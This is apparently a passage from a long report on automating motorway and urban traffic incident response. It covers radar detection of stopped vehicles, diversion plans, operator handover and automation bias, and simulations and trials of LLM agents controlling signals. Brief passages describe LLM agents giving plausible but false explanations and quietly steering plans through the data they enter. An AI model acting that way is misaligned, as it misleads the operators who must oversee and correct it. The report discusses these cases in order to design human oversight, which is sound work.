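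National Highways responded with software fixes that improved the radar's performance and filtered out repeated alerts from queuing traffic. In trials on three motorway sections, detection rates rose to between 91 and 97%, according to ORR. National Highways had installed the fixes on the other sections by mid-June 2023, but it also changed how it measured performance. The 2022 figures were based on the worst case for events that reviewers could not verify, and they counted alerts with inaccurate data as false. The new method left out unverified events, which excluded 3,286 of 3,850 alerts (85%), according to ORR's *Second annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network*.

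Most exclusions probably happened because the camera was pointing elsewhere when the vehicle stopped. An operator who gets an alert turns the camera towards the vehicle, so the recording then shows a correct detection. If the radar misses a vehicle, nobody turns the camera and the recording doesn't show the miss. Counting detections that were recorded only because an operator turned the camera would have made the radar look better than it was.

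The improvement still seems real, although its size is uncertain. On the three trial sections, the radar did better after the fixes when measured by either the old method or the new one. ORR's staff saw far fewer false alerts on a control-room visit than a year earlier. In 2024, National Highways examined some of the unverified events and found similar detection rates.

National averages also hide weak sections. In 2025, six of the 25 sections missed the detection target. On one section of the M1, the system detected 22 of 29 stops (76%), and two more detections would have put it above the target. A shortfall that small could be chance, but the same section scored 76% in 2023 and 69% in 2024, which makes chance a less convincing explanation.

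More seriously, the table reports speed and detection separately. ORR also publishes the share of vehicles detected within 20 seconds, in which time a car at 70 mph travels about 630 metres. This share was 88% in 2025, but Ames (2025), in *SVD performance worsening, new data suggests*, points out that it excludes vehicles the radar missed. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all stopped vehicles that produced an alert within 20 seconds, which was about 82% in 2023, 78% in 2024 and 75% in 2025. Highways Magazine reports that fewer than half of the sections tested in 2023 reached 80% on this stricter measure, and the worst reached 47%.

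National Highways estimates that the radar, at its 2024 performance, reduces the risk from a vehicle stopped in a traffic lane by 57.8%. The estimate comes from a risk assessment, not a count of crashes. ORR does not expect firm conclusions about the wider safety programme before 2028.

Confirmation still depends on cameras. According to *National Highways bins smart motorway camera upgrade* (Ames, 2026), the government expects National Highways to upgrade them, but the company has no plans to do so and intends to spend £46 million on replacing existing camera equipment.

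### Diversions from an approved list

A diversion affects roads that belong to several agencies, so the agencies have to agree on it before a crash happens. FHWA's *Elements of Business Rules and Decision Support Systems within Integrated Corridor Management* describes how Dallas did this for the US-75 highway. Committees from the area's road and transit agencies divided the highway into sections, wrote response plans for the most frequent kinds of incident, and approved over 400 plans. The project began in 2006 and went into operation in 2013.

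During an incident, software compares current conditions with a table of rules and proposes a plan. These are the example rules that FHWA gives, all of which also require highway traffic to be slower than 30 mph:

| Response | Lanes affected | Highway queue | Speed on frontage road | Speed on Greenville Avenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short diversion to the frontage road | 1 or more | 0.5 to 1 mile | Above 20 mph | Any |
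| Long diversion to the frontage road | 1 or more | 1 mile or more | Above 20 mph | Any |
| Diversion to both roads | 2 or more | 1 mile or more | Below 20 mph | Above 20 mph |
| Both roads, plus public transport | 2 or more | 4 miles or more | Below 20 mph | Below 20 mph |

The software also uses models that predict traffic 30 minutes ahead. A coordinator from the transit agency then accepts or rejects the plan, and the system sends accepted plans to the agencies to carry out. Dallas therefore requires the committees to approve a plan's contents and the coordinator to approve its use on the day.

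The example rules leave gaps. No row applies when two lanes are affected, the queue is two miles long and traffic on both alternative roads is moving slower than 20 mph. That may be the right result, since neither road has much room for more traffic. Even if it isn't, anyone who reads a fixed table can see the gap.

San Diego's system for Interstate 15 breaks each plan into commands, each for one system in one jurisdiction, and keeps monitoring traffic so it can recommend changes. According to Global Highways, in one test it chose the response to a highway incident entirely from automatic simulations, and the regional planning body called this the first "fully automated" handling of its kind in the country. However, FHWA's *Integrated Corridor Management (ICM) Program* describes such systems in general as having operators review and approve each recommended plan.

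According to USDOT, San Diego used performance measurements to refine its plans. Another useful measure would be how often the coordinator rejects a proposal, and why. FHWA warns that a coordinator who regularly receives unrealistic plans will rely less on the system.

### Why agencies automate warnings first

Let p be the probability that an obstruction is real. Acting on a false report costs C, and failing to act on a real one costs B. Acting is better on average when

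p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + B)

A false warning makes some drivers slow down unnecessarily, while a missing one can let a car hit a stationary vehicle at 70 mph. If a missing warning does 50 times as much harm, software should warn drivers whenever p, the probability that the incident is real, is above about 2%. By that standard, even the 2022 radar was worth connecting to the signs, since roughly one in four of its alerts was real. But the formula treats each warning separately, and drivers who pass many false warnings may start to ignore the real ones, so C, the harm from a false warning, grows with the number of errors.

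Diversions need stronger evidence. A wrong one can send thousands of vehicles past homes and through junctions with pedestrians, and an operator who cancels it cannot call back drivers who have already left the highway. If a needless diversion does as much harm as a missed one, p must exceed 50% to justify diverting traffic.

Closing a lane protects people only if it is the correct lane. If a stopped car is in lane 2 and the red X is over lane 1, the signal sends traffic towards the car, so there is good reason to have an operator check the location first. ORR's staff saw operators turn a camera to an alert in a few seconds, so the check usually takes little time.

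For reopening a lane, p is the probability that the lane is clear. Reopening it by mistake could kill a traffic officer, whereas waiting adds a few more minutes of congestion. If the mistake is 1,000 times as bad as waiting, p has to exceed 99.9%, and an absence of alerts cannot make an operator that certain. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that a vehicle is still stopped in the lane. The radar misses 15% of stopped vehicles, so if it detects nothing, the chance falls only to about 1.6%. The radar is also designed to detect vehicles, not people or debris.

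Some permissive actions are nonetheless automatic. Virginia's software, like Tennessee's, restricts how sharply speed limits fall but not how sharply they rise. A limit that is too high is less dangerous than a lane that opens too soon, because drivers can still choose a lower speed.

### What an agent that reads reports could do

An LLM agent could work on evidence that radar cannot use, such as emergency calls, police logs and written descriptions of camera images. The base rate of real incidents would be higher in these messages than in detector data, because people usually call after seeing something. Suppose the agent reads 2,000 messages a day, 400 of them about real obstructions, and wrongly reports an obstruction in 1% of the others. That makes 16 false alarms, compared with 576 from the detector stations. But the 400 messages might describe only 20 incidents, so the agent would also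 have to decide which messages describe the same one. If it groups them too readily, it could treat a report of a second crash as another call about the first.

Agreement between sources is useful only if they are independent. If a caller reports a crashed lorry in lane 2 and the agent asks an image model whether there is one, the question may influence the answer. The image model should describe the scene before it receives the caller's account.

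Temporary warnings are the best place to start. The agent could post "Report of obstruction" for five minutes, and the sign would then clear unless an operator or sensor had confirmed the report. The agent would often be slower than sensors at finding ordinary crashes. On Interstate 24 in Tennessee, the speed signs reacted on average nine minutes before the control room received a crash report, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. The agent would be more useful for hazards that have not yet slowed traffic, such as the ladder in the earlier example or a person walking on the road.

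For diversions, the agent could recommend an approved plan and show the coordinator the reports that support it. An agency should also watch for cases where the agent effectively chooses the plan through the data it enters. In the Dallas table, if the frontage road is slow and Greenville Avenue is not, changing the number of affected lanes from one to two triggers a diversion onto Greenville Avenue. An agent that only fills in the lane count from a police log could therefore determine the plan, so the coordinator would need to see where that number came from.

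The agent should not reopen lanes, because it could easily read a log entry such as "recovery truck on scene, moving vehicle to shoulder" to mean that the work is finished when it is still in progress. An officer at the scene or an operator with a clear camera view can confirm whether it is finished.

The same caution applies to filtering out false alerts, because hiding an alert from an operator has the same effect as declaring the lane clear. An agent that did this would have been tempting in 2022, when about three-quarters of alerts counted as false. If a filter had wrongly hidden 5% of the 786 correct detections in the 2025 tests, another 39 stopped vehicles would have gone unseen, and the detection rate would have fallen from 85% to 81%. It would be safer to let the agent reorder the alerts but leave all of them on the screen.

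To measure the agent's errors, an agency would need a record of incidents that does not come from the calls and logs the agent reads. Otherwise a stopped car that nobody reported would not count as a miss. The agency should measure delay from when the vehicle stops, not from when the first call arrives. A warning on the wrong side of the motorway should count as both a false alarm and a missed incident, because it slows drivers who have a clear road and fails to warn those approaching the stopped car.

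## Can an operator take over in time when the automation fails?

Incident response relies on an operator to confirm a stopped car, approve a diversion or cancel a bad plan. The operator usually has minutes to stop a bad diversion, but a wrong signal phase takes effect within seconds, before anyone in a control room can assess it. Even with enough time, an operator who has watched reliable software for months may be out of practice or may approve its proposals from habit.

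### Three handovers

When software fails, an operator takes over and needs to know which function has stopped, what the affected signs and signals are showing, and which commands were still in progress. Suppose an LLM agent has posted a diversion and will cancel it when the queue shrinks. If the agent crashes, the signs stay on, and an operator who sees only an "agent offline" alarm won't know from it that the diversion needs cancelling. At the junction, the controller switches to its backup plans automatically.

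The most direct guidance on this handover is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies. It advises infrastructure owners to write procedures for interventions, set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, and keep the ability to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. The guidance is voluntary, and each owner chooses its own thresholds.

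At a shift change, the incoming operator needs a list of open incidents, temporary closures, broken equipment and promises made to other agencies. With an LLM agent, the list should also include the recommendations that the outgoing operator rejected, and why. Otherwise the agent may propose a diversion again an hour later to someone who doesn't know it was rejected because the route passes a school. An agent could draft the shift note, but the list of active commands should come directly from the sign and signal systems, because the draft might omit one. Agencies mostly govern control-room work through their own manuals. Georgia's has more than 600 pages, according to NOCoE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support TSMO Organizations*, the report of a 2025 meeting of US road agencies.

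The control room also hands over to police, traffic officers and technicians at the roadside. They need to know which lane is closed, whether the signs upstream actually show the closure, and whether anyone can still change the signals remotely. England has rules on who commands the scene, which vary by type of incident, but people who rely on the equipment may still not know whether it is working. In the BBC's *Claims that smart motorways tech leaves drivers at risk*, a traffic officer says "I don't always know it's off" about the radar that detects stopped vehicles.

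### What automation does to its supervisor

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, is the standard account of this problem. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks tend to be rare and difficult, and the operator no longer does the routine work that kept up the skills needed to handle them.

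Physical skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After months of watching a screen, the expert may perform like the beginner. Manual takeover also tends to come when something is wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual. Knowledge fades too. Bainbridge worried that plants in 1983 depended on the skills of former manual operators, and that their successors would never acquire those skills. At the 2025 meeting, US road agencies debated how to preserve expertise as AI takes over routine tasks.

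An operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out. An operator who has to take over at once must act on much less information.

Watching for failure is no easier. People cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer decides faster and from more data than a person can, the person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, not check each step.

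Automatic control can also hide a fault. Suppose roadworks gradually reduce how many cars one approach can discharge. Adaptive control gives that approach more green, so its queue stays short until the green reaches its maximum. The operator sees the problem only when the software can no longer compensate. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. An LLM agent may fail in ways that are hard to notice, since CISA warns that such models can produce plausible but false answers.

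Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated aid recommends, or to assume that all is well when it raises no alarm. An agent's written explanation could strengthen this bias if the operator assesses the argument instead of the traffic. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors. In a control room, an operator might look at a camera before reading the agent's reasons.

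### Six signallers and a closed platform

Railway signallers do similar work to traffic operators. They direct trains from a screen, while fixed-rule equipment called interlocking prevents conflicting routes. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson had six signallers from a London signal box, all with at least five years' experience there, run the same half hour of timetable three times on a training simulator.

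In one run, the signallers set every route by hand. In another, they could set up fixed routes that repeated for each train. In the third, automatic route setting chose routes from the timetable and resolved conflicts between trains. The order of the runs varied. Fifteen minutes into each run, a researcher announced that a platform at a busy station had closed, and the signaller had to send trains around it. The signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes, and the simulator scored each run against the timetable.

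| Control method | Workload before closure | Workload after closure | Score for whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 4.40 | 5.52 | 75% |
| Fixed repeating routes | 3.31 | 4.37 | 82% |
| Automatic route setting | 1.77 | 3.69 | 85% |

Automation performed well. Workload was lowest with automatic route setting even after the closure, partly because the software kept handling trains elsewhere. But workload doubled with automatic route setting, compared with a rise of a quarter to a third with the other methods. Balfe and colleagues suggest that the signallers had to re-engage and rebuild their picture of the traffic. The simpler automation did almost as well as automatic route setting. Its score was not significantly different, and two of the six signallers did better with it.

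The experiment tested close to the easiest handover possible. The researcher announced the problem, so the participants did not have to notice it themselves. They were also experts, and half an hour was too short for their skills to fade. The simulator gave only one score per run, so the experiment did not separately measure how well they performed after the closure.

Other experiments that Balfe and colleagues review are less encouraging about undetected errors. Metzger and Parasuraman gave experienced air traffic controllers an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. It improved their performance only when it found every conflict. Röttger and colleagues found that people sampled information less often when they had more automated support. Wickens and Dixon estimated that an aid is worse than none if its reliability is below about 70%. An LLM agent might easily exceed that on average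 but still fall below it on unusual incidents, when an operator most needs help.

The signallers also controlled the automation with "reminders", electronic marks that stop anyone from setting a route over a piece of track. Reminders are mainly for safety, but signallers used them far more when working with automatic route setting, because they could also use them to control the software. A traffic management centre could control an LLM agent in the same way. An operator would mark a street as unavailable, and a safety guard would reject every plan that used it. A technician or police officer could mark a junction before taking over its signals, to prevent remote changes while people were working there.

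### When the control room loses its signs

For almost four hours on 26 October 2022, operators could not close lanes on most of England's smart motorways. National Highways had planned a two-hour outage, but faults during the restart prolonged it, its operations director said in the BBC's *Smart motorways*. The company sent out extra patrols. A campaigner told The Independent that, according to her sources, signs were also showing unwanted messages.

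An unplanned failure followed during the morning peak on 22 February 2023 and lasted about two hours. Operators could not set message signs or clear red X signals already showing, and the radar failed on several motorways, according to Highways News' *National Highways investigates Smart Motorway outage*. Keeping the last command is therefore a poor safe state for lane signals, because a lane may stay closed after the obstruction has gone while a lane with a newly stopped car stays open. Cameras still worked, and Highways Magazine reports that traffic officers went to the most dangerous locations after an emergency national meeting.

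National Highways believed that nobody was hurt in February, but this is weak evidence of how well the manual procedures worked. It reports that its radar detects more than 2,000 vehicles a month stopped in traffic lanes, or about three an hour. At that rate, about six vehicles would stop across the whole network during a two-hour outage, and most such stops end without a collision anyway.

The contingency measures also share parts with the system they replace. National Highways' *BBC Panorama on smart motorway technology* lists lower speed limits, more patrols, closer camera monitoring and recovery vehicles placed in advance. Operators can't post a lower limit if the failure also stops them from controlling the signs. Patrols don't depend on the signs, but they are slow to find stopped vehicles. If an officer passes each point every 20 minutes, a stopped car waits ten minutes on average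 to be found, compared with 16 seconds for a radar alert. Most recorded stops last five minutes or less, so many would end before an officer came past.

Cameras can fail too. On 2 April 2025, a national outage of three and a half hours affected every camera outside two tunnels, and then all the emergency roadside telephones, according to ORR. The Telegraph reported a worse earlier outage, in which a whistleblower said the control room had no radar, cameras, signs or signals. Several vehicles hit a broken-down car on the M6, according to the summary of the story in Highways News' *Newspapers blame smart motorway glitch for six-car crash*. The injuries were minor, according to the part of the Telegraph's report copied on the campaign site Smart Motorways Kill, in *Six-car pile up on smart motorway while entire safety system shut down*. The crash might have happened with everything working,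 but operators had no means of warning drivers.

Smart motorways had 306 outages in 2025, though some affected no roadside equipment. On the sections without a hard shoulder, about three-quarters of outages were power cuts. National Highways has been installing meters there because the electricity network operator has to warn metered customers before planned work. The share of power cuts that were planned rose from 29% in 2024 to 44% in 2025. With warning, a control room can lower speed limits and position patrols while its signs still work.

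### A time budget

An operator can prevent harm only if

detection + notice + understanding + decision + action < time to harm

Detection ends when a sensor or program registers the problem, and notice ends when the operator sees the alert. The operator then has to work out what is wrong and decide what to do. Action ends when the road display has changed and drivers can respond.

Some of these times are known for a car stopped on an English motorway. The radar's 16 seconds cover detection. National Highways reports that signs and signals protect vehicles stopped in traffic lanes within 90 seconds in 94% of incidents and within three minutes in the rest. It measures its target from when an incident log is created or signals are requested, which may be some time after the car stopped. In a lane carrying 1,200 vehicles an hour, one arrives every three seconds, so 30 could arrive in 90 seconds.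 No operator can warn the first of them, so they depend on the automatic sign. A time budget should also use the slow cases, here three minutes, because an average doesn't show the incidents in which help comes too late.

Now suppose an agent orders a diversion that sends 20 vehicles a minute onto a road whose next signal can pass only 12 of them. The queue grows by 8 a minute. If the road holds 160 vehicles, it fills in 20 minutes and blocks the junction behind it. Compare this with an agent that gives a side street green when the road beyond the junction is already full. Within about ten seconds, cars have entered the junction and stopped there, blocking the cross traffic. The times below are illustrative:

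| Stage | Bad diversion plan | Wrong phase choice |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 minutes | 1 second |
| Notice | 1 minute | 5 seconds |
| Understanding | 3 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Decision | 1 minute | 3 seconds |
| Action | 2 minutes | 5 seconds, for yellow and all-red |
| Total | 12 minutes | 24 seconds |
| Time to harm | 20 minutes | 10 seconds |

The operator has eight minutes to spare on the diversion, but a ten-minute phone call about another crash would use them up. If the route has a low bridge three minutes from the exit, a lorry could reach it before the operator sees an alert.

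Requiring approval before the diversion starts protects against both problems, because no lorry heads for the bridge while the operator is on the phone or checking the route. A two-minute check adds two minutes of queueing on the highway. Approval would still fail if the operator didn't know about the bridge, so the plan's restrictions should appear beside the request.

Approval cannot protect phase choices in the same way, because the controller would have to hold the current green for about 18 seconds while the operator noticed, understood and decided. If each of 100 junctions made a choice every 20 seconds, there would be 300 choices a minute. At 18 seconds each, checking them all would take 90 operators working without a pause, and their attention would start to fail within half an hour. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before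 operators notice them.

Bainbridge concluded that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. At the junction, one such response is a fixed rule that withholds the green when a detector shows that the road beyond is full. An operator can still supervise over a longer period, for example by switching off an agent whose choices have made queues grow for ten minutes.

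### Can approval stay more than a formality?

Suppose 99 of every 100 recommendations are right. An operator who approves all of them unread will also be right 99% of the time, and will work faster than a careful colleague. At 20 recommendations a shift, a bad one comes about once in five shifts. Ordinary records would show little difference between the two operators until a bad plan caused trouble. At the 2025 meeting, Kyle Nelson of Michigan's transport department argued that a human in the loop is not enough, because reviewers without expertise in the subject will give the output a cursory look and rubber-stamp it.

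An agency can begin by limiting the number of requests. If a proper check takes three minutes, 20 requests an hour leave no time for anything else. The agency might allow eight and let the others expire without action. The limit has to hold in the worst hour, for example during a power cut like San Francisco's. The European Union Agency for Railways (2022) warns that too little work is just as bad for performance as too much, so an operator who only approves plans may need other active work between requests.

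Practice in manual control can provide some of that work. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator training where this is impractical. In a traffic management centre, operators could choose the plans themselves for one hour a shift, with the agent's recommendation hidden until they had decided. This would exercise the skill and show where the agent and the operators disagree. Doing it for every incident could make performance worse. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which computer aid had this effect, because operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well. Simulator sessions should also include the loss of cameras or signs, since the agent would probably lose the same information at the same time.

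More training and procedures do not necessarily help. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's idea of irony, in which a solution makes its problem worse, to these standard remedies. For example, a ten-item checklist before each approval could become ten clicks that distract the operator from the traffic.

Tests with planted errors measure whether operators check recommendations before approving them. Software occasionally replaces a recommendation with a wrong one, such as a diversion on the wrong side of the highway, and records whether the operator rejects it. A separate program has to block the planted command even if the operator approves it. The agency should also count how often operators reject good recommendations, because an operator who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

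Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Telling operators immediately after each test that the error was planted should reduce this loss of trust, but not eliminate it. Planted errors also affect the catch rate they are used to measure. If 1% of real recommendations are wrong and 2% of all requests contain planted errors, operators see about three times as many errors as they would without the tests, and will probably check more carefully. The measured catch rate then applies only while the tests continue.

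Test results also accumulate slowly. An operator who catches 18 of 20 planted errors scores 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. An agency would do better to pool results across the control room and use them to judge the arrangement instead of individual staff. If operators keep missing one kind of error, such as a diversion under a low bridge, the agency should stop relying on approval to catch it and have a fixed rule reject those plans before anyone sees them.

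## What have language-model agents shown in traffic control so far?

In simulation, LLM agents have reduced delays after crashes and let ambulances through junctions sooner. There is much less evidence from real roads. In one trial at ten junctions in a Chinese city, an LLM drafted signal plans that people approved before use, and the researchers measured queues but not crashes.

Researchers have given language models different amounts of authority over traffic signals. *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small LLM to choose every signal phase. *VLMLight* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used LLMs for emergencies and left ordinary traffic to a smaller learned controller. Wei and colleagues built a virtual traffic police officer that adjusts an existing controller, and *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* applies fixed limits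 to an LLM's advice.

| System | Degree of authority in the tests | LLM | Simulator | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-R1 | 4, for every phase | Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, trained further | CityFlow, 12 or 16 junctions | Fixed timing, a simple formula, learned controllers, other LLMs |
| VLMLight | 4, but only in unusual cases | Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Qwen2.5-72B | SUMO with artificial camera images, 3 junctions | Fixed timing, a simple formula, learned controllers |
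| Virtual traffic police | 3 | DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4o | SUMO, 1 junction | The same controllers without an LLM |
| Advice through fixed limits | 4, within the limits | Not named | SUMO, 1 junction | Fixed timing, simple rules, a forecasting program alone |

None of the four tests degree 2, in which the agent chooses among approved plans.

### Small gains in routine traffic

At each step, Traffic-R1 receives a text listing how many vehicles are queuing and how many are approaching for each of four phases. It writes out its reasoning and names one phase, which then gets 15 seconds of green, 3 of yellow and 2 of all-red.

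Zou and colleagues trained the model in two stages. For the first, they assembled 3,000 traffic situations, each with a correct phase. A larger LLM proposed the phase, a simulation tested its effect on speeds, and two traffic experts reviewed it. The model was rewarded for naming the correct phase in the right format. In the second stage, it was trained on simulated traffic.

The most useful comparison is with max-pressure control, a formula that needs no training and gives green to the phase with the greatest build-up of queues. In one traffic pattern from Jinan, the average trip took 453 seconds with fixed timing, 274 with max-pressure and 270 with Traffic-R1. Across five patterns from Jinan and Hangzhou, Traffic-R1's trips were 1.5 to 7.3% shorter than max-pressure's. In four of the five, max-pressure achieved about 95% or more of Traffic-R1's saving over fixed timing. Waiting times improved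 more than trip times, falling by half in the busiest pattern.

In Zou and colleagues' table, Advanced-CoLight, a learned controller that had trained on the test roads, had shorter trips than Traffic-R1 in three of the five patterns, though longer waits in all five. This contradicts their claim that Traffic-R1 also beats such controllers. Traffic-R1's main advantage is that it had not trained on those roads. When Advanced-CoLight also ran on unfamiliar roads, its average trip in the first Jinan pattern rose from 247 to 347 seconds. Jacob et al. (2026) also found in *OracleTSC* that an LLM controller could move to a differently shaped junction without further training, with 17% lower travel time and 39% shorter queues.

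An earlier system, *LLMLight* (2023), suggests why the gain over max-pressure is small. Its model is instructed to favour lanes with long queues and pay less attention to distant vehicles, which is close to what the max-pressure formula does. In the tests by Zou and colleagues, LLMLight's average trip times were within about 5% of max-pressure's in every pattern, even after training on the test roads.

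### The right phase for the wrong reason

Incidents are a better reason to use an LLM, because a queue formula cannot take a written report as input. Zou and colleagues collected 200 short incident descriptions from traffic departments and used the traffic managers' recorded responses as the correct answers. Traffic-R1 chose a correct phase in 85% of cases, compared with 25% for random choice and 42% for LLMLight. DeepSeek-R1, which is about 200 times the size of Traffic-R1, was correct in 93%.

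The test is narrower than real incident response because the model must give green to one of four phases and cannot stop all traffic. In one example, a car has hit a pedestrian on a crosswalk. The test accepts either of two green phases, though a police officer at the scene might stop everyone.

Ambulances also did well with Traffic-R1 in a separate test, where their trips averaged 216 seconds, compared with 288 under max-pressure. But ambulances and other emergency vehicles made up 5% of the traffic, about 150 vehicles in an hour across 16 junctions, which is far more than a real city would see on a normal day.

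An agent can pick the right signal phase through faulty reasoning, and *ProcessLight* points out that training that rewards only the final choice can reinforce that reasoning. This criticism applies to the first stage of Traffic-R1's training, which scored only the choice and the format.

In one published example of its reasoning, Traffic-R1 seems to misdescribe the signal phase it chooses. Students are waiting to cross, and the model chooses the phase for north-south through traffic. It describes this phase as "Northern and Southern pedestrian crossing", although its instructions define it as green for vehicles. The choice may well be right, since pedestrians often cross alongside through traffic. But an operator who relied on the explanation could wrongly conclude that the vehicles had stopped.

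### What the trial on real roads measured

In the abstract of the version published in 2026, Zou and colleagues write that Traffic-R1 is in production and "manages signals affecting over 55,000 drivers daily". The appendix describes a more limited role, because regulations and safety rules prevented the model from controlling the signals directly. For routine traffic, a separate program forecasts the next day's flows from 30 days of data, Traffic-R1 drafts a signal plan, and experts at the traffic authority review and approve it. This arrangement is degree 1, whereas the simulations tested degree 4. The model can adjust signals in real time only during incidents and under expert supervision.

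The six-week trial alternated weekly between Traffic-R1's plans and manual control. During the weekday evening peak, the average queue fell from 34.5 to 31.3 (9.3%), and the maximum queue fell by 4.4%. Daily staff time fell from more than two hours to just over half an hour. The abstract gives more cautious figures, with queues more than 5% shorter and the workload halved.

Alternating weeks is a good design, but each method had at most 15 evenings, and the results include no margin of error. The forecasting program may also account for part of the result, and conventional timing software might have done as well with the same forecast.

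The results do not include crashes, near misses or the share of drafts that the experts changed. That share matters because the trial measured the model and the experts together. If the experts corrected one draft in three, the queue figures would be poor evidence for letting the model work alone. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that restrictions on the trial kept them from analysing in detail the instability caused by the model's false statements.

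Traffic-R1 replied in less than two seconds on average, well within a 15-second green light. The average doesn't show how long the slowest replies took, and the trial was a weak test of speed because the model drafted its routine plans ahead of time.

### Calling on slower models in an emergency

VLMLight uses LLMs mainly to recognise and handle unusual situations. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, describes the view from a camera on each approach. A second LLM reads the descriptions, and if it finds nothing unusual, a small network trained by reinforcement learning chooses the phase. If it finds an ambulance or a crash, three LLM agents take over. The first sorts the descriptions by phase, the second chooses a phase and explains why, and the third checks that the junction allows that phase.

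Wang and colleagues tested VLMLight on simulated versions of junctions in South Korea, Hong Kong and France. Emergency vehicles waited up to 65% less than with reinforcement learning alone, and ordinary traffic did less than 1% worse. The baseline is weak on the first measure, because a controller trained only to reduce total delay isn't trained to favour ambulances. An agency would want to compare VLMLight with equipment that lets an ambulance request a green light by transmitter. VLMLight's cameras would then be most useful for vehicles that lack one.

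The test data also limit the evidence. The researchers trained the small network on 20 minutes of traffic from each junction and tested the system on another 10. The simulator generated the camera images, so the vision model did not have to deal with a dirty lens or glare from a wet road.

The routing does not fully solve the response-time problem. Wang and colleagues describe LLM reasoning as orders of magnitude slower than a reinforcement-learning controller, yet in their design two large models must describe and assess the scene before the fast controller can act. It would be safer to run the fast controller continuously while the LLMs monitor for emergencies. *CoLLMLight*, a system for cooperation between junctions, similarly runs its reasoning separately so that signal decisions stay timely.

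The third agent's job does not need an LLM. A few lines of ordinary code can check whether a phase is on the permitted list, and they will give the same answer every time.

### Telling a controller about a blocked lane

In their tests of the virtual traffic police officer, Wei and colleagues had it adjust two conventional controllers. One of them uses max-pressure, which gives each phase a score by adding up one term for each movement that the phase serves:

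score = sum of c × w

Here w is the pressure, which is the queue waiting to make the movement minus the queue on the road it leads to. The weight c is the lane's saturation flow. The phase with the highest score gets the green light.

Suppose 12 cars are queuing from the east, 18 from the west and 20 on the north-south road. If the roads beyond are empty and every weight is 1, the east-west phase scores 30 and gets the green light. Then a crash blocks the western approach and its 18 cars can't move. If the LLM sets that approach's weight to 0, the east-west score falls to 12 and the north-south road gets the green light. If it sets the weight to 0.5, the east-west score is 21, still above the north-south score of 20, so the east-west phase keeps the green light even though most of its cars are blocked.

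The LLM made this kind of mistake when it worked without examples. In a test with roadworks, it gave completely blocked lanes a weight of 0.5 or 0.7, depending on its instructions. When Wei and colleagues then let it look up six past incidents (three crashes and three sets of roadworks) with the recommended response to each, it set those weights to zero.

With these examples, the system reduced average delay after a crash in heavy traffic from 306 to 232 seconds (24%) with the max-pressure controller. With the other controller, which optimises its timings against a short forecast, delay fell from 216 to 185 seconds (14%). The gains for roadworks were 4 to 10%. Without the examples, some results were worse than with no LLM. In moderate traffic with roadworks, GPT-4o's changes to the forecasting controller increased average delay by 9%.

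Wei and colleagues also tested the system on two kinds of incident for which it had no examples. In heavy traffic with max-pressure, it eliminated ambulance delays that had averaged 98 seconds. In the other test, elderly pedestrians crossed at 0.7 metres per second. With DeepSeek-V3 and max-pressure, 84% of them finished crossing during the green on the system's first attempt. A second LLM then reviewed the decision and stored its feedback, and 99% finished on the next attempt.

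About one pedestrian in six was still on the road when the green ended, so learning from the first attempt is harder to accept here than when a mistake only lengthens a queue. The reviewing LLM would not have prevented this, because the published algorithm stores the LLM's verdict in the database for later use and sends the current numbers to the controller regardless. A caption in the same paper implies that only verified outputs reach the controller, so the actual software may be stricter.

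The results measure delay, queues and completed crossings, but not how long the LLM took to reply.

### Advice that ordinary code can overrule

The fourth design uses an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences of data, to predict queues and waiting times a minute ahead. A controller uses the forecast to propose an action, and consults the LLM only when queues or waiting times jump or when two signal phases have nearly equal priority for the green light.

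The LLM returns a form containing an action, a duration and an explanation. If the form is invalid, the system uses the controller's original proposal. Otherwise a filter enforces a yellow of 3 seconds and a green of 10 to 45 seconds, so an LLM extension that would bring the green to 60 seconds is cut to end at 45.

Nobody has shown how well language-model agents control traffic signals. The abstract of *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* presents improvements in traffic as findings, but the results section calls its figures "illustrative simulated results" that should be replaced with actual simulation outputs. The 14% reduction in waiting time during a traffic surge and the zero rule violations are therefore placeholders, although a correctly written filter would ensure zero violations whatever the LLM proposed.

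### Where researchers have tested these systems

Sabir and colleagues graded their 42 groups of transport systems on two scales. The C scale describes what the model does, and the E scale describes the most realistic setting in which researchers have tested it.

| Level | Meaning | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The model takes no part in decisions or actions | 12 |
| C1 | It recommends, and someone else acts | 8 |
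| C2 | It carries out a limited action | 8 |
| C3 | It sees the results of an action and changes a later decision | 14 |
| E0 | No test of the task | 0 |
| E1 | Test on fixed data | 21 |
| E2 | Simulation that responds to the system | 20 |
| E3 | Controlled trial in the real world | 1 |
| E4 | Sustained routine use | 0 |

A high C level does not mean a system works well. LLMLight reaches C3 because it receives updated queues from the simulator before it chooses again. The only C3 group that researchers tested beyond simulation involves a self-driving car, not a traffic controller. Only four of the 42 groups deal mainly with signal control and public operations, and none of those four got beyond simulation.

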